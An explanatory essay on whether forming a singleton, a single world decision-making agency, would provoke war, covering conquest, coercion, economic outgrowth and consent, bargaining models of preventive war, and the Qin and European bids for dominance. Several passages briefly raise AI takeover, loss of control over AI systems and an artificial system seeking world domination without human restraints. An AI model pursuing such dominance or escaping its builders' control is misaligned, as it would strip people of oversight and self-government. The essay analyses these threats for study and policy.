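# The risk of war in forming a singleton: conquest, coercion, preventive attack and consent

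## What a singleton is and the ways one could form

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Bostrom says such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

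No empire has ever met that definition on a world scale, and neither does the United Nations, whose members keep their own armies. Today's world is multipolar in the broad sense that two or more independent powers stand at the top.

Some writers hope that a singleton would permanently remove the danger of great-power war. But the attempt to form one could start such a war. A singleton could prevent every threat to its supremacy, so the states that lost out could not reverse the result later. A state that expects to be subordinate to it therefore has a reason to fight while it still can.

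### Wider than world government

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine, provided that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a modern chess program is far better than a casual player at chess. The stage before it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of US-China rivalry by the Washington think tank CNAS, defines AGI as AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Such an AI could do most of the jobs in an ordinary office.

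Two of Bostrom's other examples have no ruler. In the first, every sufficiently advanced culture comes to hold fundamentally the same values, and those values and the people who embrace them together form an "agency" in Bostrom's loose sense. In the second, a single moral code spreads across the world. This might happen if the code required its followers to favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check who else did, outsiders would gain by joining, and each new member would increase the disadvantage of staying out. The code would amount to a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society.

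World government is therefore one kind of singleton among several, though a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could contain many groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does, and a superintelligent one might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Pablo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that the requirement is for humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

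Because the concept is so broad, the risk of war depends on who would form the singleton and how. A bid for world dictatorship would give every other state a reason to mobilise its forces, but a slow convergence of values would not. A single figure for "the risk of forming a singleton" would therefore mean little.

### Why anyone wants one

In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which every party would be better off if all held back, but any party that held back alone would lose out. Arms races are the clearest example. They are expensive even when no war follows, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction. Bostrom also gives the example of a race to colonise space, which would burn up resources that all could have shared. The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled such a race. A singleton formed early might also stop one state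 or small group from using a technological lead to harm or dispossess everyone else.

*Existential Risks* (2002), an earlier paper by Bostrom, sets out the remaining case. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves at will, so they would evolve very fast. Minds that spent resources on unproductive activities, which Bostrom calls "hobbies", would be outcompeted by minds that didn't. These hobbies might include much of what people now value. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a neighbouring society that didn't would then outgrow it. Protection therefore works only if there are no independent neighbours, which requires a singleton.

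Bostrom offers this chain as a suggestive narrative, not a proof, and the arms-race argument carries more weight in debates about war. But treaties have limited some arms races among states that stayed independent, so the argument for a singleton also needs the premise that such partial measures will eventually fail. Bostrom writes only of problems that "may be unsolvable" with many independent agencies. He also thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, chiefly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. That trend concerns the size of political units and is a poor guide to whether the last step would be peaceful.

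### The danger of the transition and the danger of the result

A singleton might turn out badly. Bostrom lists the ways in which a world of many states limits the damage when one state turns bad: rivals overtake it or intervene in it, its people emigrate, foreign technology enters, and better-run societies give its reformers a model. None of these would operate under a bad singleton, which might last indefinitely if surveillance were good enough.

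The risk of war in forming a singleton is separate from whether the singleton would be good. An attempt to create a benign world republic could start a nuclear war, while a world tyranny could form without any fighting. Bostrom discusses the risk in two sentences. He says that some routes to a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group tries to impose it on powerful rivals, and adds in brackets that trying to prevent a singleton could also be costly and risky. These sentences cover both sides of the same conflict, since a war over supremacy requires one side to seek it and another to resist. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a war is.

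The two dangers affect each other. The worse rivals expect a power's rule to be, the more they will risk to avoid it, so a power that could show its rule would be mild might face less resistance.

If a bid to form a singleton relies on AI, the builders may also lose control of the system. Published odds often combine this risk with the risk of war. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post on how the AI race could end, puts the chance that the leading project tries for sole dominance at two in three, and the chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe at one in four. These are one person's guesses. The author mainly has an AI takeover in mind, and agrees in a reply to a comment that a global nuclear war would not count as an existential catastrophe. The implied three-in-four chance of catastrophe is therefore not an estimate of the chance of war.

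### Conquest and coercion

One power could conquer the rest. To do so, it would need what Bostrom later named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book, advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A supermarket chain has a similar advantage in a small town if it can afford to undercut all the other shops until they close, and to do the same to any newcomer.

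The advantage is always relative to the opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that would have let its owners dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. Several states can already destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons, but none can use them to rule it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that AI could supply such a lead the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems eventually do most AI research, so progress speeds up and even a small gap between the leader and the rest keeps widening. The leader then uses its systems to develop military technology, including missile defences and cyberweapons that might disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It can then neutralise its opponents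 easily and shut down every other AI programme. The doctrine assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI systems throughout.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle on this route. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, states that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Whether any technology could do that is disputed.

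An actor that has the advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that hold humans back would not apply to an artificial system. One such factor is people's reluctance to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

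Coercion needs the same superiority, or a belief in it, but the rivals give in before any fighting. Amadori and colleagues write that the leader could stop other programmes "either through threat or actual military engagement". *Existential Risks* gives an early example. A laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, other laboratories are close behind, and the same technology will soon let small groups make self-replicating devices that could destroy the biosphere. A coalition of states sets up controls and monitoring, presses the holdouts to join, and uses "force or the threat of force" if persuasion fails. Bostrom's coalition wants to control only one technology, but a body that could impose such controls on every state would already hold many of a singleton's powers.

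Threats also risk war, because a threat works only if the other side believes it and prefers to yield. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sketches how a leading state might try to avoid relying on a threat. The state secretly gets close to a decisive advantage, and the other nuclear powers find out. It offers them token concessions, they underestimate what is coming, and it uses the extra months to secure the advantage. The plan depends on the rivals misjudging their position. If they judged it correctly, they could respond with sabotage or an attack.

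### Outgrowing rivals

A country might also grow so much faster than the others that resistance became pointless. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony for the research organisation RAND, Mitre distinguishes this possibility, in which AGI might shift the instruments of national power more broadly, from the military one, in which it might produce a sudden "wonder weapon".

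Forethought, a research organisation, works through the economics in a post that it labels speculative. When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. AGI might alter that, because output could then buy more labour in the form of machines, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise. The post models a country's output as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

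where Y₀ is its starting output, t is time and k is a constant. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Take two economies that start at 2 and 1, with k at 0.01 per year. After 40 years they stand at 10 and about 1.7, a ratio of six to one. After 49 years they stand at 100 and just under 2, a ratio of about fifty to one. The formula sends the larger economy to infinity in year 50, so no real country could follow it to the end, but it shows how a modest lead could become an overwhelming one.

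Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. According to the post, this is plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent, and the United States and its allies together already exceed half.

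Copying is the more serious difficulty, because countries behind the frontier can adopt what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI companies would also have strong commercial reasons to sell their services to foreign factories. The post concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A bloc that succeeded would set a precedent that some of its members could use against the others. If 51 people out of 100 outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 might then do the same to the remaining 25.

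A country could outgrow the rest of the world economically without aggression and without breaking any international norm. Forethought deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force to stop it, so this route may be less safe than it looks. For a rival, being subordinated through growth may be as permanent as being conquered, and the rival would see it coming in years of published statistics.

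### Consent

States could also agree to unite. Bostrom suggests that support might build slowly if global coordination problems became more pressing, or quickly after a disaster. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which he describes as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, were each founded after a world war. If it takes a war to make states willing to unite, their consent comes too late to prevent that war.

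An agreement might instead centre on AI. In another story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear powers move all advanced AI development into one inspected complex and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. The post classes this as a multipolar outcome because no nation dominates. By Bostrom's definition it looks more like a jointly owned singleton, since one agency would hold the highest authority and shape the rest of history.

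The line between consent and coercion is also blurred. Amadori and colleagues quote a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win the AI race. They would accept limits on the technology in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the benefits. Aschenbrenner expects the adversaries to accept these seemingly generous terms because they have no other option. A fair test of whether a union is voluntary is whether a state that refuses to join can carry on much as before.

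### What rivals might do

All these routes lead to consolidation, the point at which others can no longer undo one agency's supremacy, even by joining forces. Before that point rivals can still act, and people often confuse the few terms that describe what they do.

A state starts a preemptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack, like a man who sees a fist drawn back and hits first. It starts a preventive war to stop an expected future loss of power, when no attack is imminent. A boy acts preventively if he picks a fight in spring with a smaller classmate who is growing fast and will be stronger than him by autumn. Unlike a preemptive attacker, who believes that war is coming anyway, a preventive attacker starts a war that might not have happened otherwise.

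Writers do not always use the terms this way. *Existential Risks* uses "preemptive" for action against a state that refuses controls on dangerous nanotechnology, although that state has planned no attack. By the definitions above, the strike would be preventive. Bostrom argues, however, that the decision to press on without safeguards must itself count as aggression because it endangers everyone else. A power bidding for control may also start a preventive war to keep others from catching up, just as its rivals may start one to keep it from pulling away.

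A bargain would often suit both sides better than a war, but a commitment problem can prevent them from reaching a bargain. A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both parties, but both know that one of them would later gain by breaking it. For example, a seller will not hand over a car in return for monthly payments from a stranger who is about to leave the country, even if the price is fair. A future singleton's promise of noninterference has the same weakness, because nobody could enforce it after the singleton consolidated power.

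Two strategies aim to keep the period before consolidation peaceful. The first is sabotage deterrence, in which rivals discourage a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The second is restraint, in which the leader shows, before it becomes dominant, that it would not use dominance to threaten other states' survival.

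The prospect of a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if the advantage is unattainable, because rivals act on what they expect. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the risk of an all-out AGI race to the expectation that whoever arrives first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* imagines intelligence chiefs telling their government that another nuclear state is within three months of superintelligence and of technology that can disable the country's nuclear forces. It predicts tension above the worst of the Cold War. Attacking in response to that warning would be preventive rather than preemptive, since nobody has ordered a strike on the country, but its leaders might see little difference if they had only three months left in which they could still retaliate.

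## Why a state facing permanent subordination may attack first

Leaders who attack because they have only three months left in which they could retaliate may be acting rationally, even though the two governments could negotiate. For the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the central puzzle about war is why governments fight instead of negotiating. War kills people, uses up money and destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would have done better to accept at the start whatever terms the war ends on.

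Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would cost each side 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war, so the possible deals range from 40–60 to 60–40. This range exists because war is costly, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs.

An explanation of a war must therefore show both why a state hoped to profit from fighting and why it could not get as much by bargaining. Fearon thinks the usual account of preventive war fails to show the second. In that account, a declining power attacks because a rising power might attack it later. But the rising power does not want to fight while it is still weak, and the account does not explain why it doesn't offer concessions to prevent the attack.

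### Why bargaining can fail

One possible answer is private information. Each government knows more than its opponent does about its own forces and resolve, and it has reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. Honest disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because the other side has no reason to believe it, and a state that reveals how it plans to win may no longer be able to win that way. Fearon sees this second problem in Japan's position before it attacked Russia in 1904.

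Some prizes also can't be divided, such as a throne with two claimants. Fearon doubts that this matters often, since states can usually add side payments. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize is a case of Fearon's remaining answer, the commitment problem. If a war would give each claimant an even chance of the throne, a coin toss would give them the same chance without any deaths. The claimants don't toss a coin because the loser could still go to war afterwards.

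Inspectors and spies may help with information problems, where governments misjudge each other's strength, but they do little about commitment problems, where governments judge each other correctly and still cannot trust a deal to last. Powell points out that learning more about an opponent can even make war more likely, as when Britain became convinced in 1939 that it could not accommodate Hitler.

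### Fearing the peace

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the two states agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims. The rising state makes a demand in every period, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand more, and the declining state will give way because its chances in a war will be poor. The declining state foresees this and attacks now "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it never expects an invasion.

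A would-be singleton might likewise have no plan to invade anyone, and its rivals might believe that. They would still know that it would set the terms of every later bargain, whether over borders, trade or their own form of government.

The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain nothing by demanding them, and neither would need to fight now. But both sides know that the declining state would by then be so weak that fighting would ruin it, so the threat is not credible.

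Powell shows that war follows if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The rising state can offer its rival concessions today from what there is to divide now. It can also promise later concessions, but only up to the point where it would rather fight than keep making them. If power shifts too fast for these concessions to make up for the declining state's losses, that state does better by attacking at once.

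Preemptive war works in much the same way. In the territorial example, suppose whichever side strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each side then expects 60 from striking first, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. A state that holds back gives its opponent the advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), discussing Powell's result, explain that this is equivalent to a large and rapid shift of power.

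### A worked example

In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The prize might consist of territory, favourable trade terms and influence over neighbours. Both states value a benefit next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war gets the entire stream. One state is declining and would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.1 from next period on. Fighting reduces its payoff by c.

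If it fights now, it can expect half of 10, less the cost of the war:

5 − c.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. Next period the rising state needs to offer only enough to prevent a war. By then a war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − c, or 1 − c, to the declining state. If c is more than 1, that is worse than getting nothing, so the declining state will accept nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most

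1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − c),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. The declining state fights if 5 − c is greater than this, which is true whenever c is below 4.

Suppose a war would reduce each side's payoff by 3. The declining state expects 2 from fighting and only 1 from waiting, so it fights. The rising state also expects 2 from fighting. Both know that a permanent even split would have given each of them 5. The rising state would sign such an agreement today, but it would have no reason to keep the agreement next period.

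Fearon's published inequality omits the floor at zero. With these numbers it gives a threshold of 31, but only by letting the rising state take more than the whole prize. Powell's more general condition for a breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here B is the value of the whole stream, δ is the discount factor, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting at time t. The left side measures how far power is about to shift, and the right side is the surplus the two states keep by staying at peace. If each side would lose 1 by fighting, each could secure 4 today, which leaves a surplus of 2. Next period the rising state could secure 8, worth 7.2 today, so the shift is 7.2 − 4 = 3.2. Because the shift is larger than the surplus, no deal can hold.

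The threshold of 4 applies if the rising state will take everything it can after the shift. It might instead keep only what it could secure by fighting. War is then certain only if it costs each side less than about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 4, the outcome depends on how hard the declining state expects its rival to bargain.

### When the loss is permanent

So far subordination has been worth 0, as if the declining state lost only its share of the prize. Losing its sovereignty could cost it much more, including control of its own laws and any means of protecting its people. Suppose it values permanent subordination at −10, as bad as permanent possession of the whole prize is good. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, and the state fights if 5 − c is greater than −8, so the threshold for c rises from 4 to 13. The state would accept a war that cost it more than the entire prize, because it is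 now fighting mainly to avoid a loss.

This figure assumes that a state which fights and loses ends up with 0 rather than −10. That might be true of a war that left the winner too damaged to dominate anyone. Against a would-be singleton, defeat would more probably bring the subordination the state was trying to avoid. In that case, fighting now gives the state an even chance of 10 and an even chance of −10, which is worth 0 before costs. The threshold rises to 8, which is twice the original figure but less than the whole prize.

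Every further unit of harm from subordination raises this last threshold by 0.4, because waiting brings subordination for certain one period later, which counts as 0.9, while fighting brings it with probability 0.5. So for any fixed level of harm from war, a state would fight if it expected subordination to be harmful enough. Nuclear war complicates this, because it could destroy the country whose independence the government was trying to save. A government that expected retaliation to kill most of its people might put c far above 8.

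Patience also matters more when a loss is permanent. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the stream is worth 100 and the threshold in the original example rises from 4 to 49, but the rising state can still hand over at most 1 before the shift. A government that plans for generations will therefore find anything it is offered this year trivial compared with a permanent loss.

Powell describes another motive for war that does not require a shift in power. Bostrom lists avoiding the cost of arms races as an advantage of a singleton, but that cost can also be a reason to fight. States that deter each other must pay for their forces indefinitely, while a victor could stop paying. In Powell's model, if the states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms. President Eisenhower worried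 in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. The motive applies as much to a state seeking supremacy as to its rivals.

### What weakens the motive

The worked example is an extreme case because it assumes that the shift in power is certain, sudden and permanent, and that a victory now would prevent it for good. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Subordination is again worth 0, the losses from a full-scale war are at least 1, and the two states split the prize evenly while the old balance of power lasts.

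| Change to the example | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | The declining state attacks if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − c | 1 | 4 |
| The shift has only an even chance of coming | 5 − c | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| The attack is sure to work, but only delays the shift by three periods | 1.72 − c | 1 | 0.72 |
| The old balance returns after five periods | 5 − c | 3.66 | 1.34 |
| The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 takes eight equal steps | 5 − c | 5.05 − 0.9c | It never attacks |

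A state has much less reason to attack first if it doubts that it will be subordinated. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists several things that a rival of the United States might be unsure of: whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each of these an independent 50% chance, it would put its chance of subordination at one in eight. In the example, it would then prefer to wait even if war caused it no losses.

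Fear of subordination does not always make a state more willing to attack when it is unsure the shift will come. If defeat and subordination are both worth −10, an even chance that the shift never comes lowers the threshold from 8 to about 0.6. War itself carries an even chance of the outcome the state fears, so a government would have to be fairly sure of the threat before the gamble made sense.

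*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models such doubt by having a new military technology reach each state at an unpredictable time. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. Because states act on what they expect, they may fight to prevent a shift that would never have come, or do nothing before a large one. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did.

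They also qualify Fearon's claim about fearing the peace. In Fearon's model, power shifts once, in one direction. If later inventions could favour either side, a state may expect a future war anyway, and that expectation gives it more reason to fight now.

An attack that only delays a rival preserves the old balance for a few more periods, after which the attacker is back where it began. The threshold of 0.72 is low for a war, but the losses from a raid on a laboratory might fall below it. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack would probably be less destructive than a full war, though the attacker might have to repeat it.

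A declining state has less to fear from a shift in power that will reverse, and Patell and Guest think rivals might expect to catch up with an American lead in AI. But a temporary lead also gives the leader a reason to attack. In the example, taking everything for five periods and then splitting evenly is worth about 7 to the leader. A war it has a 90% chance of winning is worth 9 minus its losses from fighting, so it gains by attacking if those losses are less than about 2. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

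If the rising state grows stronger more slowly, the declining state may have no motive to attack. When the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 0.05 per period, one period's prize is enough to make up for each drop, so a peaceful deal is possible even if war would do little damage. Fearon notes that a rising state may therefore gain by limiting its own strength or handing over some of the sources of that strength. He sees an example in the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", under which a European state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too.

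Bas and Coe doubt that compensation could work when one state is developing a decisive new weapon. Giving up land before the weapon arrives would not cancel the coming shift in power, so the declining state would soon demand more. After the weapon arrives, the declining state can no longer demand anything. The transfers needed to offset a very powerful technology would also threaten the existence of the state that made them.

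Even when a state rises slowly, its rivals can suddenly lose much of their power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which states bargain over land, and each piece of land makes its owner slightly stronger. The states never fight as long as small concessions shift power only slightly, but they may fight if one piece, such as a mountain pass, shifts it abruptly. Consolidation could cause a similarly abrupt shift, since other states can combine to resist only until then. To reassure its rivals by slowing down, a leading state would have to stop before that point, and its rivals would have to be able to see that it had stopped.

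### Hidden programmes and estimates of progress

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, whereas earlier theory had concentrated on shifts caused by economic growth. The difference matters because rivals can deter an investment by threatening to attack. If they can see the investment perfectly, the threat works and peace holds. If they might miss it, the government is tempted to complete it in secret. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. A response on the political science blog Duck of Minerva identifies the model's main innovation as the delay between an investment and the resulting increase in a state's strength, which gives its rival time to attack.

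Debs and Monteiro's peaceful outcome requires that a state choose to hold back and that its rivals be able to see whether it has. Rivals could watch a country outgrow them year by year, but its government would hardly agree to stop growing. A government could agree not to build a superintelligence, though rivals might find it hard to tell how far its laboratories had got.

Rivals may know that a programme exists but be unsure of its progress. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this situation, with one state working on nuclear weapons and another seeing its efforts imperfectly. If they have no agreement to stop the programme, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Much depends on luck in when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. The observer may find out too late, provoke a crisis over suspected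 progress, or start a war over a programme that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe find that the progress of real nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most such confrontations went.

In the model, the danger ends once the weapon exists. Bas and Coe prove in an appendix that the two states then always reach a bargain on the new terms. The pressure to attack is therefore greatest just before the expected success, when a wrong estimate does the most harm. A race for a decisive advantage in AI would also be most dangerous just before the expected success, and outsiders might have little evidence of how close that was apart from the size of the data centres and what their spies could learn.

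Bas and Coe find that policies meant to delay a nuclear programme, or to monitor it more closely, may encourage proliferation instead, so better intelligence is not a sure remedy. In separate work on nonproliferation deals, they find that states tend to make deals either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes it is close to success. Late deals are backed by the threat of immediate conflict rather than sanctions, yet they have to offer the proliferator more generous terms. A state that expects those terms later will refuse an early deal and keep building. If the same holds for AI, a laggard's willingness to bargain at the last moment could give the leader a reason to press on until then.

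### Whether states are rational and act as one

These models assume that each state acts as a single rational person. Fearon leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm, although he considers such cases very important in practice. Powell shows how such leaders can cause a war that the state as a whole should avoid.

Suppose a government has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. The country can expect 0.54 of the prize from fighting and up to 0.64 from a deal, so the country as a whole should make the deal. But suppose also that whichever faction holds office keeps nine-tenths of what the country gets and must give the rest to the opposition. The governing faction has an even chance of staying in office if it makes peace, and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. It therefore expects about 0.44 of the prize from war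 and at most 0.32 from peace. The opposition could promise to compensate it for making peace, but would have no reason to keep the promise once in office.

Subordination to a singleton might be much worse for rulers than for the people they rule. A population might live tolerably under a foreign power that dismissed or imprisoned its government. If the government decides whether to go to war, the value of subordination in the model depends on the government's own fear of losing everything, and −10 may understate how bad that outcome is for it. But a ruler promised a safe and wealthy retirement might give up a country's independence on terms that its citizens would have fought to avoid.

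The assumption that leaders are rational is equally doubtful. If leaders reasoned as the models require, they would sometimes conclude from an opponent's refusal to back down that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case of this in an international crisis. Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that leaders and their advisers often overrate the precision of their information, especially when leaders have no combat experience or when the officials who run diplomacy do not help make the estimates. Such unwarranted certainty can make war more likely, because a government convinced that a rival was three months from supremacy would lack the doubt that might otherwise have kept it from attacking.

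A commitment problem does not guarantee war, even between rational states. *War Is in the Error Term* treats Fearon's conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. He thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much readier to risk war, but did not produce the war by itself.

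## What past bids for dominance and past preventive wars show

Germany's leaders in 1914 feared a neighbour's growth and took a great risk to stop it. Other governments have watched one state outgrow them all and done little until they could no longer win. This happened in ancient China, where seven large states competed until Qin conquered the other six and founded an empire in 221 BC. Early modern Europe went through a similar contest but stayed divided.

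*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares the Chinese contest from 656 to 221 BC with the European one from 1495 to 1815. In both, independent states with their own armies, envoys and alliances fought each other for centuries. In the book that followed, Hui (2005) challenges the assumption that Europe was destined for checks and balances and China for a single ruler.

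### How Qin won

For three centuries the ancient Chinese states behaved much as European balance-of-power theories predict. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate the others and failed. Alliances stopped some of them, including Chu in 656 BC, and others overextended themselves.

Until 356 BC, Qin was one of the weaker powers and mostly fought defensively. That year it began reforms. The court removed the nobility from government, built an administration that reached individual households, gave land to every registered man, taxed most of what the land produced, and introduced universal conscription. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before the reforms and 51 of the 95 after them. It won 47 of those 51.

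Qin's victims could have united against it, a policy contemporaries called *hezong*, the uniting of the weak against the strong. But Hui counts only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances. The other three beat Qin in battle, but never badly enough to stop its rise. Meanwhile the six other states kept attacking each other for territory, in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded when its target was already fighting another enemy.

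Qin's rivals also misjudged where the danger lay. Until 288 BC Qi was at least as strong as Qin and looked more threatening. In 284 BC, with Qin's encouragement, an alliance crushed Qi, the state best able to resist Qin. In the models of preventive war, the declining state knows which rival is rising. The Chinese states faced several rising rivals, and their most effective coalition mistakenly attacked Qi instead of Qin.

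Qin worked hard to keep its rivals divided. In 312 BC, when Chu and Qi were allied and each was stronger than Qin, the king of Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon the alliance. Chu accepted, but Qin gave it only six *li*. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks and lost both, and Qi did not help him. In 279 BC Qin wanted to invade Chu without being attacked from behind, so it asked Zhao for peace, and Zhao agreed. Seventeen years later Qin invaded Zhao. When Zhao's army held out, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have its commander dismissed, and then destroyed the army. Qin also killed many defeated soldiers so that the losing states could not rebuild.

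It is hard to say when Qin's supremacy became irreversible. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and on paper the other six states together could no longer match it. Yet ten years later an alliance under the sole command of a general from Wei drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, his king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only then. If historians with the whole record can place consolidation a decade apart, governments at the time had little chance of knowing how long they had left to act.

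Submitting to Qin did not save any state. Han and Wei gave up territory piece by piece without fighting, and Qin annexed what remained of Han in 230 BC and of Wei in 225 BC. Hui points out that a power seeking universal rule must eventually attack its followers and neutral states as well as its enemies. This gives third parties a reason to join a coalition early, but in China it was seldom enough to make them do so.

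### Why the European bids failed

Hui's explanation of why no power came to dominate Europe starts with how rulers paid for war. The French kings and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain, Austria and much else in the sixteenth century, hired mercenaries through private contractors and paid for them by borrowing and selling public offices. These methods produced large armies quickly, but they gave away future revenue, and unpaid troops mutinied or went over to the enemy. Neither the French nor the Habsburgs could decisively defeat the other, and even a fairly weak coalition could stop a power that was so often close to bankruptcy.

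Revolutionary France ended much of this. It introduced conscription, direct administration and promotion by merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. But he depended on allies in a way that Qin did not. He raised 600,000 men to invade Russia in 1812, and about half came from allied states that could change sides. Qin's army against Chu was reportedly the same size and came entirely from Qin's own population, although France alone probably had more people than all the warring states together. Because Napoleon needed the states he defeated as allies, he could not destroy their armies for good, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt theirs and turned on him. Britain was rich enough to pay them to do so.

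Historians disagree about how much the coalitions contributed to Napoleon's defeat. Several argue that he defeated himself, because European states spent most of the period appeasing France, joining it or keeping out of the way, and combined effectively only after the Russian campaign had ruined his army. Hui replies that neither overexpansion nor balancing is enough to explain the outcome, because a state seeking universal rule has to keep expanding, and its success depends on its strength relative to the resistance. That seems right, but it suggests that Europe was rather lucky to escape.

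Germany's bids in the twentieth century fit the same pattern. Hitler divided his opponents, above all through the pact with Stalin in August 1939, which let Germany defeat Poland and France before it attacked the Soviet Union in 1941. The coalition that beat him relied on Soviet manpower and American industry. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) cites the historian Ludwig Dehio's observation that powers from the edge of the system, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened to save the European balance of power. A bid to dominate the whole world would leave no outside powers to intervene.

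### When coalitions form

The usual theory holds that states will combine against any state that threatens to dominate them. Kaufman and colleagues collected studies of seven settings outside modern Europe, including the Assyrian Middle East, ancient India, the rise of Rome and pre-Columbian Mesoamerica, to find out whether this had happened there. The outcome was repeatedly hegemony, in which one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviews four books on the subject and finds strong grounds against the idea that a balance is the normal condition of international politics.

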